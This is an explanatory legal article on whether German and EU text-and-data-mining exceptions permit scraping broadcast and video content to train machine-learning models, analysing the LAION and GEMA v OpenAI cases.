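# Scraping Broadcast and Video Content for Machine-Learning Research under the German and EU Text-and-Data-Mining Exceptions

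## What does downloading a broadcast copy, and whose rights does it touch?

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Historians mine newspaper archives, linguists mine recorded speech, and developers of machine-learning systems mine collections too large for a person to watch or read. Such analysis nearly always starts with copying, and in the EU copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission. Two exceptions remove that requirement. The research exception allows universities and similar bodies to copy works to mine them for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out. The general exception allows anyone to copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the rightholder has declared a reservation, or opt-out.

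Both exceptions come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Digital Single Market (DSM) Directive. Article 3 contains the research exception and Article 4 the general one. Directives require member states to adapt their own law, and Germany did so in its Copyright Act, the Urheberrechtsgesetz (UrhG), with the research exception in § 60d and the general one in § 44b. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965) is the official English translation of the UrhG and includes amendments up to June 2021.

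The phrase "text and data" includes broadcasts and videos as well as documents and tables. Recital 8, in the Directive's preamble, lists sounds and images among the things people mine. The German definition in § 44b(1) UrhG covers digital or digitised "works", which include films under § 2.

Suppose a group at a German university wants to train a speech-recognition model. It writes a script that downloads 5,000 hours of programmes from a public broadcaster's online media library (*Mediathek*) and 1,000 hours from a video platform. A company lends computing power for the training, and the group works with researchers in two other EU countries. The group would like to publish a dataset and the trained model. The company, the partners and the publication each complicate the case, but the first questions are what the script copies and who holds rights in it.

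### From the server to the training file

This section uses one file as its example, an hour-long documentary about a river, with a narrator reading a script, music composed for the film, and a pop song over the credits. Each step is tested against the right of reproduction. § 16(1) UrhG defines this as the right to produce copies, temporary or permanent, by whatever procedure and in whatever quantity. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29/EC (the InfoSoc Directive), as quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), covers direct or indirect, temporary or permanent copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Neither definition depends on the purpose of the copying, which matters only in deciding whether an exception applies.

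The broadcaster's server sends the documentary, often in short segments, and the script joins them and saves the result to the university's disk. That download is a reproduction. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a press release from the Federal Court of Justice, reports that the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg reached the same conclusion about downloading the preview image of one photograph. The ruling came in the LAION case, a photographer's suit over a dataset for AI training.

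Storing the recordings creates more copies. The group keeps a backup, moves the files to a faster disk, and sends a set to the company's machines if the training runs there. Under § 16(2), transferring a recording from one medium to another is also a reproduction, so each of these copies needs permission or an exception of its own. So does any copy sent to the partners abroad.

Next, software separates the soundtrack from the picture and cuts it into utterances of a few seconds. It may also save some still frames, for instance to read speakers' names from on-screen captions. These partial copies also count as copying. Philipp Hacker's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites *Infopaq*, in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that even eleven words may be a reproduction if they reflect originality. One sentence of narration can therefore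 be enough to copy the script. A clip of only running water copies no part of the script, but it still copies the film producer's recording, and the producer's right does not depend on originality. Saving stills also touches the broadcaster's rights, which under § 87(1) no. 2 expressly include taking photographs of its broadcast.

The last preparatory step is converting the recording into numbers. A speech recogniser typically receives sound as 16,000 measurements per second, which software then condenses into a list of values for how much energy the sound has in each frequency band during each slice of a few hundredths of a second. It is unclear whether that list is still a copy of the documentary. The European Parliament and Council gave the normalisation of data as an example of a step at which copying covered by copyright may occur. Hacker discusses the equivalent step for text, in which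 software splits sentences into tokens and represents them as vectors, and leaves open whether the mathematical operations are separate reproductions. He points out that someone must at least temporarily copy the content before software can convert it, which is also true of sound. A sensible working test for the number files is what a person could recover from them. Values from which software can regenerate intelligible speech are hard to distinguish from any other compressed audio format. A table of how many words per minute the narrator speaks is a fact about the programme, and recital 9 of the Directive confirms that mining mere facts needs no authorisation under copyright law. Much derived data falls between these two cases.

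During training the software reads the files again, usually many times. In Szpunar's view, using protected works to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, involves acts of reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law (2025)* says more cautiously that training "may" involve them. Both concern text rather than speech, but the early steps are so similar that a different answer for audio would be surprising. Whether the finished model also contains copies is a separate question. It depends on memorisation, which means that the model stores training material in a way that lets someone reproduce it recognisably.

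Authors also control adaptations of their works, but under § 23(3) UrhG, cutting or converting a work needs no separate consent if it is done for exclusively technical reasons in the course of mining under § 44b or § 60d.

### Why the exception for temporary copies is not enough

Watching the documentary in a browser also creates copies in the computer's memory, but these don't need the broadcaster's permission because § 44a UrhG covers them. It applies to temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an integral and essential part of a technical process, and have no independent economic significance. Their sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use or a transmission in a network by an intermediary.

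A stored corpus fails several of these conditions. The group's 6,000 hours take up roughly 690 gigabytes as plain 16-bit audio. The files are not transient, because they stay on a disk for months while the training software rereads them. They are not incidental either, because assembling them was the purpose of the download. A speech corpus that other laboratories would like to have surely also has economic significance of its own.

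The European Parliament and Council recognised this gap in recital 18, where they justified the general exception partly by miners' uncertainty about copies that do not meet all the conditions for temporary copying. They also left the older temporary-copying exception in force for mining that meets those conditions. A program that reads a stream, computes a few statistics and discards the sound at once might therefore need only § 44a. The group cannot work that way because its training takes repeated passes over the same recordings, and someone has to check transcripts against the sound.

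### One programme, many rightholders

Several people and companies hold rights in the documentary. In addition to the authors' copyright, the law gives related rights to people and companies that perform, record or broadcast. The UrhG regulates each related right separately, so one has to check whether the mining exceptions cover each of them.

| Who holds the right | What it covers in the example | Provision | How §§ 44b and 60d reach it |
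|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Script, film as a work, composed music | §§ 2, 15, 16 | Directly |
| Film producer | The recording of picture and sound | § 94; § 95 for footage that is not a work | § 94(4); § 95 |
| Broadcaster | The programme as broadcast | § 87 | § 87(4) |
| Performers | The narrator's and musicians' performances | §§ 77, 78 | § 83 |
| Music producer | The recording of the pop song | § 85 | § 85(4) |
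| Database maker | The catalogue of the media library | § 87b | § 87c(1) nos. 4 and 5 |

The exceptions apply in the same way to most of the rows. §§ 44b and 60d are in Part 1, Division 6 of the UrhG, which sets out the uses people may make without permission. That whole division "applies accordingly" to performers, music producers, broadcasters and film producers under §§ 83, 85(4), 87(4) and 94(4). Two provisions are excluded for broadcasters, § 47(2) sentence 2 on deleting recordings of school broadcasts and § 54(1) on remuneration, but neither affects mining.

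§ 95 extends § 94 to moving pictures that lack the creativity of a cinematographic work, such as the feed of a fixed harbour camera or a casual phone clip. The person who produced such footage has a film producer's right in it, and because § 94 applies as a whole, the exceptions apply too. Much of the 1,000 hours from the video platform may be footage of this kind.

The database right protects a systematic collection whose maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. A media library may well qualify, although money spent on making the programmes arguably does not count. The right covers copying the whole or a substantial part, and also repeated and systematic copying of small parts if this conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably impairs the maker's interests. A script that works through a catalogue for weeks comes close to that description.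 § 87c(1) lists the particular uses permitted under this right, including general mining (no. 4) and research mining (no. 5); Division 6 does not apply as a whole.

The EU exceptions cover the same rights more directly. Articles 3 and 4 of the DSM Directive are exceptions to Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, which gives the reproduction right to authors, performers, music producers, film producers and broadcasters. They also apply to the rights under the Database Directive 96/9/EC and to the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the DSM Directive, which could be relevant if the group took videos from a newspaper's site.

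In practice, one party often holds many of these rights. Where a contract leaves doubt, §§ 88, 89 and 92 treat authors and performers as having granted the film producer the rights needed to use the film. If the public broadcaster produced the documentary itself, it probably holds most of the rights the group would need. But § 89(3) leaves the copyright in a pre-existing novel, the screenplay and the film music untouched, and the record company behind the pop song has its own rights. The broadcaster's permission would therefore not necessarily cover the whole file. On the platform, an uploader who films a monologue at home may be author, producer and performer at once, but a chart hit playing in the background brings in other rightholders. Clearing 6,000 hours of such material by contract would be hopeless, so the exceptions are valuable to the group because they cover all these rights without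 anyone having to identify the rightholders first.

### The two exceptions side by side

Germany had a mining exception before the EU did. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2017), the federal law gazette, published the first § 60d on 7 September 2017, and it took effect in 2018. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) described the provision as a new permission for mining in scientific research. The DSM Directive followed on 17 April 2019, and the present German text dates from June 2021. Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021) told its staff that the new text removed the duty to pay for research mining and made mining for other purposes, including the development of artificial intelligence, lawful without payment.

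Raue (2019), in *Rechtssicherheit für datengestützte Forschung*, describes the principle behind the research exception as a "right to read" that now includes a "right to mine", so researchers who may look at a source may also have a computer analyse it. He notes that the general exception makes mining easier for companies, though rightholders can withdraw their content from it.

| | Research exception (Article 3, § 60d) | General exception (Article 4, § 44b) |
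|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions; in Germany also individual researchers with non-commercial aims | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Lawful access | Necessary | Necessary |
| Reservation | Not possible | Possible; for online works only in machine-readable form |
| Contract terms against mining | Rightholders cannot rely on them | No such rule |
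| Storage | For as long as the research or the checking of its findings requires, with security measures | Only for as long as the mining requires, then deletion |
| Sharing of copies | For non-commercial purposes, with a delimited circle for joint research and with individual outsiders who check its quality | No permission to share |
| Payment | None | None |

Lawful access means that the miner was entitled to access the work. It includes access to content that is freely available online, as the European Parliament and Council stated in recital 14.

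The row on contracts shows one of the sharpest differences between the two exceptions. Margoni and Kretschmer, in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, describe both as mandatory for the member states but only Article 3 as also "imperative". Article 7(1) of the Directive makes contract terms contrary to Article 3 unenforceable, but it does not cover Article 4. In German law, § 60g(1) likewise covers § 60d but not § 44b, and § 87c(6) makes the same distinction for databases. A platform's contractual ban on mining therefore does not stop a group that qualifies for the research exception, but a group that relies on the general exception has to take it seriously.

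White and Bogataj Jančič, in *Articles 3-4*, go a step further and write that neither contracts nor technical protection measures, such as encryption or copy locks, can prevent mining under Article 3. On the second point German law is less generous than this sounds. § 95b obliges rightholders to supply the means of using the exception to people with lawful access, and § 95a still forbids those people to break the lock themselves. The duty under § 95b extends to general mining too, so technical measures separate the two exceptions less than contracts do. (The official translation prints "section 44" in § 95b where § 44b is meant.)

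Both exceptions cover copying, but neither permits putting the documentary on a public website. That would involve the separate right of making available to the public (§ 19a UrhG), which is the right to offer a work so that people can access it when and where they choose. § 60d(4) makes a narrow exception for research partners and reviewers. The group's plan to publish a dataset will therefore need closer attention, depending on whether the dataset contains recordings or only data derived from them.

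The exceptions can apply together. Article 4(4) leaves the research exception unaffected, and in the LAION case the Hamburg appeal court found that both exceptions covered the defendant's download. The group could therefore still rely on § 44b if it lost the research exception. It could lose that exception because § 60d(2) excludes research organisations that cooperate with a private enterprise if that enterprise has a certain influence over them and preferential access to the findings. The company that lends the computing power is not necessarily such an enterprise, but the contract with it is worth reading carefully. Under § 44b alone, the group would have to respect reservations, delete its recordings once they are no longer needed for mining, and stop sharing copies with its partners.

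Article 7(2) of the Directive also subjects both exceptions to the three-step test in Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, and it must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests.

### Who decides what the exceptions mean

In Germany, a copyright suit typically starts in a Regional Court (*Landgericht*) and goes on appeal to a Higher Regional Court (*Oberlandesgericht*). A party that obtains leave may then appeal on points of law to the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*). In the LAION case, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the photographer's claim on 27 September 2024. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025 but granted leave for a further one. The Federal Court held its hearing on 3 September 2026, and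 Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for its decision. Until then, the Hamburg judgments are the best German guidance available, though they do not bind courts in other disputes.

Because the exceptions come from an EU directive, the Court of Justice of the EU in Luxembourg has the final say on what they mean. A national court that is unsure how to read EU law can pause its case, refer questions to the Court of Justice, and then decide the dispute in light of the answers. Beckmann (2026) reports a broadcasting case that followed this route, in which the Federal Court had to decide whether a retirement home infringes broadcasters' rights by feeding satellite programmes into its residents' rooms. The reference has a 2024 case number. The Court of Justice answered on 30 April 2026, and on 3 September the Federal Court followed that answer and found no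 infringement. The LAION case may also be referred. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the Federal Court as "poised" to refer it, in which case the court would issue a list of questions on 17 December and a decision might take another two years.

In *Like Company v Google*, a reference pending before the EU Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion as Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The opinion does not bind the judges, but KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that they often follow such advice.

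The opinion's discussion of training deserves some extra caution. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the case, Szpunar advised the judges to declare the two questions about training inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He discussed the questions anyway to assist the Court, but warned that some of his views on them are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not rule on training.

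## Is building a dataset text and data mining?

Before it trains a model, the university group has to download its recordings, check them and discard the unusable ones. § 44b(2) UrhG permits copies "for" text and data mining, and § 60d(1) uses the same definition of mining for scientific research. The group therefore needs to know whether assembling a training collection is itself mining, or only preparation for training, which may not be mining. The main German case on this is *Kneschke v LAION*. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) describes the first judgment in that case as the first public German court decision on mining in the context of machine learning.

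### How LAION built its dataset

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for machine learning. According to LG Hamburg (2024), the judgment of the Regional Court (*Landgericht*, LG), LAION held its founding meeting in July 2021 and built the disputed dataset in the second half of that year. The dataset is essentially a table of 5.85 billion rows, each pairing a link to an image on the public web with a description of that image. The table does not contain the images themselves.

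LAION did not have to search the web for them. It started with a dataset from Common Crawl, a US foundation that has been collecting web content since 2008, which already contained image addresses and descriptions. It then worked through these in four steps:

1. LAION extracted the address of each image from the older dataset.
2. It downloaded the image from that address.
3. Software compared the content of the image with the description.
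4. If the two matched well enough, LAION entered the address and the description in its new table. Otherwise it discarded the pair.

*Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, mentions CLIP as the filtering method. CLIP is a neural network from OpenAI that scores how well an image and a text match. For example, a company logo with the description "fishing boats at dusk" gets a low score, so the filter removes the pair.

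One of the billions of images was by Robert Kneschke, a Berlin stock photographer, as heise online's *AI Training* reports. He had licensed it to a picture agency, which sold the full version and showed a watermarked preview on its website. LAION downloaded the preview. The agency's terms forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", and Kneschke relied on them as a reservation. He asked the court to prohibit LAION from copying the photograph to create AI training datasets. He had also asked how widely LAION had used it, but both sides declared that request settled at the July 2024 hearing. The courts therefore had to judge only one download from 2021, not the published table or any model later trained with it.

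The parties also disagreed about whether LAION had deleted the photograph after checking it. LG Hamburg did not resolve this, so the case offers limited guidance to a group that intends to keep its recordings.

### The Regional Court separates the dataset from the training

LAION accepted that it had copied the photograph, but argued that several exceptions covered the copy. It first relied on the exception for temporary copies in § 44a, arguing that its software had deleted the images automatically. LG Hamburg rejected this because the deletion happened only as a result of LAION's programming, and because LAION had deliberately downloaded the images to obtain them before the analysis began. This reading is strict, since somebody has to program every automatic deletion. If other courts adopt it, even a program that analyses a stream and immediately discards the sound may need one of the mining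 exceptions.

Kneschke argued that the download was not mining either. He said mining uncovers information hidden in data, whereas scraping for AI exploits the works' creative content and ultimately produces competing works. He added that lawmakers had not had such uses in mind, that LAION itself called its dataset "uncurated", and that the German legislature had expressly excluded the creation of parallel archives.

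The court readily found that LAION's download of the picture met the definition of text and data mining. LAION had downloaded the picture to check whether it matched its description, and the court regarded this as information about a "correlation" within the meaning of § 44b(1). LAION's disclaimer called the dataset "uncurated", but this made no difference because the term only warned that nobody had searched the dataset for disturbing content.

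The court also doubted that anyone could separate hidden information from creative content in a digitised work. A speech recogniser, for example, has to learn from the narrator's delivery of the script which sounds correspond to which words. One could call that correspondence either a pattern hidden in the recording or the content of the performance.

LG Hamburg rejected the argument about competing works because Kneschke was treating three stages as one: creating a dataset, training a network with it, and using the trained network to generate new images. While LAION was assembling its dataset, nobody could know whether training would succeed or what a network would later generate. The court therefore considered a general hope of one day obtaining AI-generated content too vague a basis for deciding whether creating the dataset was lawful.

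The court also did not accept the claim that lawmakers had overlooked AI in 2019. It observed that progress since then has mostly made the networks more capable and has changed the collection of training data much less. It also relied on Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover the collection of training data. The German government had taken the same view in 2021 when it explained the bill that became § 44b. Even a study that Kneschke himself submitted as an exhibit, commissioned by the authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, accepted that the exception probably covers the creation of datasets before training.

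However, the court dismissed the claim under the research exception rather than the general one, because it thought the agency's terms were probably a valid reservation of rights. It treated LAION as a research organisation.

### The appeal court finds that a match is already information

The Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the judges agreed with the Regional Court that the research exception applied. They went further by holding that § 44b also justified the download, because the agency's reservation was not machine-readable.

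CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, another law firm's account, explains the court's reasoning on mining in more detail. LAION's software had checked whether this one photograph matched its description. The judges called the result a correlation, because statisticians also use the word for connections between phenomena and because it can describe a mutual relationship between two objects. They added that § 44b(1) refers to information "in particular" about patterns, trends and correlations, so the list is open and a match is at least some other kind of information. The comparison therefore met the definition by itself, whatever LAION or anyone else did with the dataset afterwards, so the court did not have to decide whether training a generative model is mining.

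The fallback argument, which relies on "other information" rather than "correlations", is the better one. In statistics, a correlation normally describes how two quantities vary together over many cases, so one picture that fits one caption is not a correlation in that sense.

It also makes the definition very broad. Almost any automated check produces some information, so a developer could download a film, have a program measure its length, and call this mining. But § 44b(2) permits a copy only for the analysis and requires the miner to delete it once it is no longer needed for the mining. Measuring a film's length takes a moment, so it could justify a very short-lived copy but not a permanent collection.

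The two law firms disagree about how much the court decided. Bird & Bird write that it extended the exception to the training of generative AI, and point out that the judges cited Article 53 of the AI Act. CMS report that the judges considered it irrelevant whether later training meets the definition, and the Federal Court of Justice summarises the ruling the same way in a press release translated by CEPIC. This narrower account is more convincing, because if the judges considered the question irrelevant, they did not answer it. The Hamburg judges did hold that the exceptions cover preparation for training, including compiling datasets.

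The Munich Regional Court had already accepted that creating a dataset can be text and data mining when it decided a suit over song lyrics in November 2025, brought by GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI. The headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of laws and judgments, states that § 44b covers copies made while creating training material but not copies made while training the model. That judgment is also under appeal. The two German courts that have examined § 44b in most depth therefore agree that creating a dataset can be mining, although only the Munich court had to address training.

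The Munich judges ruled about a month before the Hamburg appeal court, and so reached this result without its reasoning to follow.

### The three-step test

Kneschke also argued under the three-step test that the mass use of works to train generative AI conflicts with their normal exploitation, because it helps to replace authors or exposes them to free competition. LG Hamburg answered that the copying at issue served only to compare images with descriptions and enter the results in a table, and that nobody had claimed this made the photograph less valuable. The court treated competition from future AI images as a separate matter. It reasoned that Kneschke's view would prohibit mining altogether, since one can never rule out that somebody will use the results to train a competing network.

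That last step goes a little too far. A court could distinguish between a developer with no particular product in mind, like LAION, and one with a concrete plan to compete. For example, a company that collects a narrator's recordings to sell a synthetic version of her voice knows it is entering her market.

According to Bird & Bird and CMS, the Higher Regional Court applied each step of the test in turn. It treated § 44b as a special case because of the limits written into the provision. It found no conflict with normal exploitation, since the copying was purely internal and did not compete with selling or licensing the photograph. In weighing the parties' interests, it counted in LAION's favour that the comparison required the copy, that LAION was not acting commercially, and that Kneschke could have prevented the copying with an effective reservation.

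The university group can use the first two of those points, but not the third if it relies on the research exception, because rightholders cannot opt out of that exception. This probably does not defeat its argument. Recital 17 of the DSM Directive describes the potential harm from the research exception as minimal, since only research bodies and similar institutions benefit from it.

A broadcaster might have a better argument at the second step than Kneschke did. LAION took a watermarked preview and the agency still had the full image to sell, whereas the group's script takes whole programmes at viewing quality. Copies on a university disk don't draw viewers away, but a broadcaster that also licenses its archive to developers of speech technology could argue that each free download replaces a licence. The Hamburg courts did not have to consider such a market.

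At EU level, Szpunar concludes in his opinion in *Like Company v Google* that the three-step test does not require a different interpretation of the mining exception, even for training language models.

### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke confirmed on his website that he would appeal again (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*). The Federal Court heard the case, I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. According to an agency report from that day, Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, regardless of whether anyone later used it for training. He also confirmed that the download was a reproduction. The remaining question was whether an exception justified it.

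Kneschke's lawyer now argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had only ever compared one image with one text. LAION's lawyer called the same comparison a textbook example (*Musterbeispiel*) of mining. The German wording favours LAION, because § 44b(1) expressly includes the analysis of a single work. The Directive's definition does not mention single works, and recital 8 associates mining with large amounts of information, so Kneschke's argument has some basis in EU law. But LAION ran its comparison billions of times, and the argument works only if a court looks at each comparison in isolation. It would also oddly mean that a scholar could lawfully run ten thousand films through a program but could not do the same with a single film.

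When the hearing ended, it was still unclear whether the court would refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. Preiss expected a referral on mining, machine-readable reservations and the research exception. As of 6 December 2026, the appeal is pending, and the decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish.

The judges could avoid the question of machine-readable reservations by finding that the research exception applies. The definition of mining is harder to avoid, because LAION can win under either exception only if its comparison was mining.

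### From captions to subtitles

The group's closest equivalent to LAION's filter is a program that checks whether subtitles match speech. The program transcribes what the narrator says and counts the differences from the subtitle. Engineers call the result the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and additional words, and *N* is the number of words in the subtitle, which serves as the reference. Suppose the subtitle in the river documentary reads "In spring the river floods the lower meadows", but the narrator says "often floods". The narrator has added one word to the subtitle's eight, so the rate is 12.5%. If the limit is 20%, for example, the group keeps the clip. If the next subtitle appears four seconds late and belongs to a different sentence, nearly every word differs and the group discards the clip.

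This is legally very similar to what LAION did, because software compares a recording with its accompanying text and reports whether they match. The Hamburg reasoning does not depend on the material being a photograph.

Many of the 1,000 hours from the video platform will have no subtitles. For these, the group could instead use software to identify the language, find the passages with speech or count the speakers. None of these checks compares two things, so they fit less easily under "correlation" and depend more on the appeal court's fallback of "other information". If the Federal Court or the Court of Justice narrows the definition, this part of the collection is more likely to fall outside it than the subtitled programmes.

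Casual clips that are not creative enough to be works should cause no extra difficulty. LG Hamburg found that Kneschke's picture was protected at least as a simple photograph, a category that requires no creativity. It applied the mining exceptions without deciding whether the picture was also a work.

| What the group does | Information it obtains | Does the Hamburg reasoning cover the copy? |
|---|---|---|
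| Downloads programmes to compare speech with subtitles | Whether sound and text match | Yes, the situation is closely parallel |
| Downloads clips to identify languages or find speech | Language, position of speech | Probably, as "other information" |
| Converts files for one of these checks | None from the conversion itself | Yes, as a necessary step in the analysis |
| Downloads a catalogue with no analysis in view | None | No |
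| Keeps matched clips to train a model | None from the comparison, which is finished | The courts did not decide this |

The comparison with LAION does not hold for bulk storage. When Kneschke accused LAION of creating a parallel archive, LAION replied that it had not stored the images permanently and had recorded only links. A group with 6,000 hours of programmes on its disks could not say the same. CMS warn that a case could turn out differently if a dataset stores works permanently or serves purely commercial purposes.

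The analysis can still come some time after the download, because the statutory test is what the copy is for. LG Hamburg accepted, when discussing research, that people often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions from it. Downloading in March for a comparison in May is therefore defensible if the comparison was the reason for the download. Saving a whole media library because programmes might disappear, or might be useful one day, is archiving. The group would do well to write down the planned analysis before running the script and to keep the match scores as evidence that it carried the analysis out.

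The group should also download only what the analysis needs, since the appeal court gave weight to the fact that LAION's comparison required the copy. Matching speech with subtitles requires the soundtrack and the subtitle file. If the platform offers the soundtrack separately, the group has little reason to save the picture, except for programmes in which it wants to read speakers' names from the screen.

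The group needs the recordings for the comparison only until the filter has run. LAION could stop at that point because its product was a list of web addresses, but the group still needs the recordings for training, since a speech recogniser learns from the sound itself. Matching speech to subtitles does not justify copying for training, so the group needs a separate legal basis for that copying.

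## Is training a model text and data mining?

The university group wants to keep its recordings after comparing them with the subtitles, to train a speech recogniser. If training is a form of mining, the mining exceptions can cover these copies. Otherwise the group has to delete them or get permission, even if it is a research organisation, because both exceptions use the same definition of mining.

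### Where training makes copies

To train the recogniser, software loads a batch of clips into memory. The model predicts the words in each clip, and the software compares the prediction with the subtitle. It then adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct words become slightly more probable. At five seconds per clip, 6,000 hours make about 4.3 million clips. Mathematically, the software looks for weights $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible:

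$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

*N* is the number of clips, $x_i$ is the sound of one clip and $y_i$ is its subtitle. $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the subtitle given the sound. A language model learns in much the same way, but from text alone. It predicts each word of a text from the words before it, so it scores better if it can continue the text from memory.

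The corpus on disk consists of copies, the software makes working copies when it loads clips into memory, and the finished weights may contain copies of memorised works. People who argue about "training" often mean only one of these kinds of copying. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment in *GEMA v OpenAI*, remarks that German scholars disagree partly because they assume different facts.

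### The argument that generative training is something else

Tim Dornis, a legal scholar, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, argue in a 2024 study, which Kneschke submitted to the Hamburg court, that the exceptions do not cover generative training. In their view, mining looks for information that works contain, such as how often newspapers mention floods, whereas a generative model learns authors' phrasing, word order and composition. They call the first kind of information semantic and the second syntactic, and they regard training on the second as a use of the works' expression.

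Opponents also point out that the exceptions predate OpenAI's November 2022 launch of ChatGPT by more than three years. They argue that lawmakers had in mind researchers and companies that analyse large collections and publish findings. In their view, lawmakers gave rightholders no payment because they expected such analysis to do little harm, and they were not asked whether the exceptions should also cover training models that write songs.

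The third argument is about competition. In *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, Dornis and Nicola Lucchi describe AI outputs as possible "functional substitutes" for the originals. They argue that substitution matters when a court applies the three-step test, not when it decides infringement, and conclude that the test's limits are incompatible with using the mining exception for generative purposes.

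Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* develops this point with the US legal concept of market dilution, under which a mass of cheap machine-made works can shrink the market for human ones even if no output copies any particular work. The post places this harm in the second step of the three-step test, conflict with normal exploitation. It also rejects the usual reply that rightholders can opt out, because individual authors face technical burdens and a reservation cannot reach works that are already in a training set. According to IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), courts must take the steps in sequence, and an exception has to pass all three. The exception would therefore fail if a court found a conflict at the second step, however valuable the technology.

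### The argument from the wording

Those who argue that the exceptions cover training start with Article 2(2) of the DSM Directive, which defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from digital text and data. Training is automated, and it adjusts the model's weights to fit regularities across millions of examples, which one can fairly call patterns and correlations. The definition does not limit what the miner may do with the information afterwards.

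The statutory definition also does not draw Dornis and Stober's distinction between semantic and syntactic information. A linguist who runs novels through a program to find each author's favourite verbs and typical sentence length is studying expression, and it would be odd to deny that this is text mining. LG Hamburg had already doubted that hidden information can be separated from creative content. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI, but it also contradicted the distinction when it accepted that mining may extract word choice, expressive range and repetition, and that a developer may transfer such information into a model's parameters.

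The historical argument is harder to assess. LG München I cited a Commission communication of April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, to show that EU lawmakers knew developers trained models on data. It added that recital 3 of the Directive calls for future-proof rules and recital 18 mentions the development of new applications and technologies. When explaining § 44b in 2021, the German legislature went further and named machine learning as a basic technology for artificial intelligence. But a German explanation from 2021 cannot prove what the EU meant in 2019. In 2018 most machine learning in practical use classified, translated or transcribed things, so the history supports the university group's case better than a chatbot maker's.

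LG Hamburg's argument from the AI Act also supports treating training as text and data mining. Opponents can answer that a provider deals with reservations when it collects material, so the Act's duty to respect them may concern only the corpus. This objection has some force for memorised copies. It is weaker for training in general, because developers collect the corpus in order to train on it and would have little use for a right to collect without a right to train.

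In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that training a language model is not, as such, reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. That may be true of much of what the weights contain, but it is hard to accept for the working copies, since the software has to load a clip or passage before training on it. Bonadio writes that more evidence on the technical steps would be valuable, and argues in the alternative that Article 4 permits the copying where no valid reservation exists.

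Those who consider training to be text and data mining have the better argument about the definition. The competition argument is a more serious objection, because an act can meet the definition of mining and still fall outside the exception under the three-step test.

### GEMA v OpenAI and nine song lyrics

GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models 4 and 4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, and sometimes for the refrain or a particular verse. The chatbot answered without searching the web. For 4o, the lawyers used customised versions of the chatbot, with web search switched off and an instruction to act as an expert who knew all song lyrics. The answers altered some of the lyrics, but the judges found the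 songs clearly recognisable.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how a user can do this, it gave the chatbot a thirteen-part riddle that asked, among other things, for the result of six times six and the surname of the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers produced lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought this demonstration helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed thirteen leading questions to get a few lines, whereas GEMA had simply asked for the songs. The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

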